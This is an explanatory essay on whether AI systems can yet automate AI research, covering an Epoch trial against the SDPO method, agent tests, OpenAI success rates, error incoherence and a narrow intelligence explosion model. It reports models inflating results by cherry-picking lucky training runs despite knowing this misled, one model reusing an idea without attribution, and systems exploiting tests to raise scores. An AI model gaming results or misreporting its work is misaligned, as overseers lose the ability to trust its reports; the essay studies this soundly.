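Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to each invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. They compared each result with that of SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

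Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores, even though they had noted in their own reasoning that this would make the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Keeping the best score inflates results because scores vary by chance. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above average.

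Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing the method after several failed experiments. So the difficulty for these models lay partly in carrying out the idea. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that models are scoring far better than they would have a year ago.

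The trial set a high bar, because SDPO is a published success and most human projects don't lead to anything as good. If only one human team in ten would have found a comparable method with the same resources, we should compare the AI's success rate with one in ten. A company could also run a hundred attempts and keep the best, but experts would then have to spend a great deal of time finding the real success among a hundred reports that all describe one.

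*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents had trouble choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach and start again.

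Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. But the agents had trouble abandoning a bad approach, as Lambert would expect, because making small improvements to one approach doesn't reveal whether a different one would be better.

The problem also appears outside research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

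### Which research tasks can AI finish?

OpenAI has figures for a much larger range of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how OpenAI's coding agents are speeding up its research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks the agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
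|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones. If agents were equally likely to fail at any moment of any task, their October success rate on the longer tasks would be 46% of 46%, or about 21%. The actual figure of 35% suggests that failures cluster on certain tasks, as we'd expect if agents are reliable at some kinds of work and poor at others.

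AI's success rate varies widely by type of task. EconoTimes reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The simplest version of the brittleness charge would not predict this, because a computer can test whether code works and how fast it runs, whereas someone who watches a training run has to judge whether an odd result matters. Perhaps the code has to fit into a large system with many requirements, while most problems in a training run look familiar. How easily we can check a task is only one of the things that affect how hard it is for AI.

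These are the company's own estimates for the tasks its researchers chose to hand over. If researchers learned to avoid giving agents hopeless tasks, success rates would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If researchers started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate how much the agents had improved. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

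### Do abler models fail coherently?

A machine that pursues the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes, while a brittle one might make a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task repeatedly and splitting their errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes.

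Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, so its error is all bias. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so its error is all variance. Both are off by ten every time. If we average 25 answers from each, the first model is still off by ten, but the second is typically off by two.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". They found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Model size had mixed effects, but in several settings larger models failed more incoherently than smaller ones. They therefore expect future AI failures to be more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

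This is some evidence against the paperclip story, at least for models like today's. It doesn't show that more capable models are less reliable, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, not the total error. If bias contributes 80 units of squared error and variance contributes 20, incoherence is 20%. If a better model cuts both to 10, incoherence rises to 50%, even though the total error has fallen by 80%.

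Erratic errors could also do less harm to a self-improvement loop than consistent ones, because a company can run an agent several times and keep a result that passes a test. This doesn't work if there is no good test or if every run makes the same mistake. So erratic errors matter least in research with good tests, where AI is already strongest.

### How quickly a gap can close

Claims about what AI can't do have often gone out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of reasoning tests begun by François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In this test, a system has to work out the rules and the aim of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so a brittle system ought to do badly.

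*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in its benchmark, but the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, according to test results that Mowshowitz collected, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that a model's performance can depend heavily on the software around it. OpenAI had earlier raised GPT-5.6's score with two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed its record of events so far. Some apparently poor judgement may therefore result from poor memory, which is easier to fix.

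The rise is strong evidence that a weakness can disappear within a year once researchers have a test for it. It's weaker evidence about research judgement. A player finds out fairly soon whether a move helped, but a research direction may take months to fail, and researchers have no score to help them decide when to give up. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. Better tests of judgement might let them improve it, but Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

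### Could a brittle system drive a narrow explosion?

A narrow intelligence explosion could happen if enough of AI research consists of work whose results are easy to check. AI would keep getting better at tasks such as writing fast code and making training cheaper, while its judgement improved slowly or not at all.

A small model shows what this depends on. Let N be skill at checkable work and J be research judgement, and suppose that N improves at the speed

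dN/dt = kN^0.8 J^0.3.

Doubling N makes progress 74% faster, and doubling judgement (J) makes it 23% faster. If judgement stays fixed, the growth exponent is 0.8, so each doubling of N takes longer than the last. If judgement rises in proportion to N, the exponent becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

In this example, judgement contributes less than checkable skill, but whether progress runs away depends on it. If the exponent on N alone were above 1, a narrow explosion could happen with no improvement in judgement. The model may also be too favourable to runaway progress, because it lets unlimited skill make up for poor judgement. If every project needs some judgement that only people can provide, the bottleneck formula applies and the speed-up has a ceiling.

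AI has already made some improvements of the checkable kind. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how an AI method called TTT-Discover rewrote a small program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The new version was more than 15% better than the best human one. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best people, but was better executed.

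The same post contrasts such gains with deeper ones, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, a new method called Muon, devised by humans, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It came from original research into how to adjust a network's connections during training, not from polishing existing code.

Shallow improvements can add up and still run out. Suppose AI finds forty, each of which cuts training time by 2%. Together they make training 2.2 times as fast. If there are no more to find, the next gain requires a deeper idea like Muon, which may then make another forty possible. An AI that finds each set in a day would save researchers months of work, but if people need a year to find each deep idea, progress would soon be limited by how quickly they find them.

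A narrow explosion could also fail because test scores stop being a good measure of research ability. Each round of improvement needs some signal to replace a person's judgement. If that signal is a test, a system that learns to exploit it can raise its score without getting better at research, as the models in Epoch's trial did when they looked for lucky runs. The next generation would then build on improvements that weren't real. A company can guard against this with new tests and human checks, but both take time and are hardest where the work is most original.

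Even an explosion that stopped at this point could do serious damage. It's easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded, so hacking could improve as fast as programming even if AI never learned to choose a good research question.
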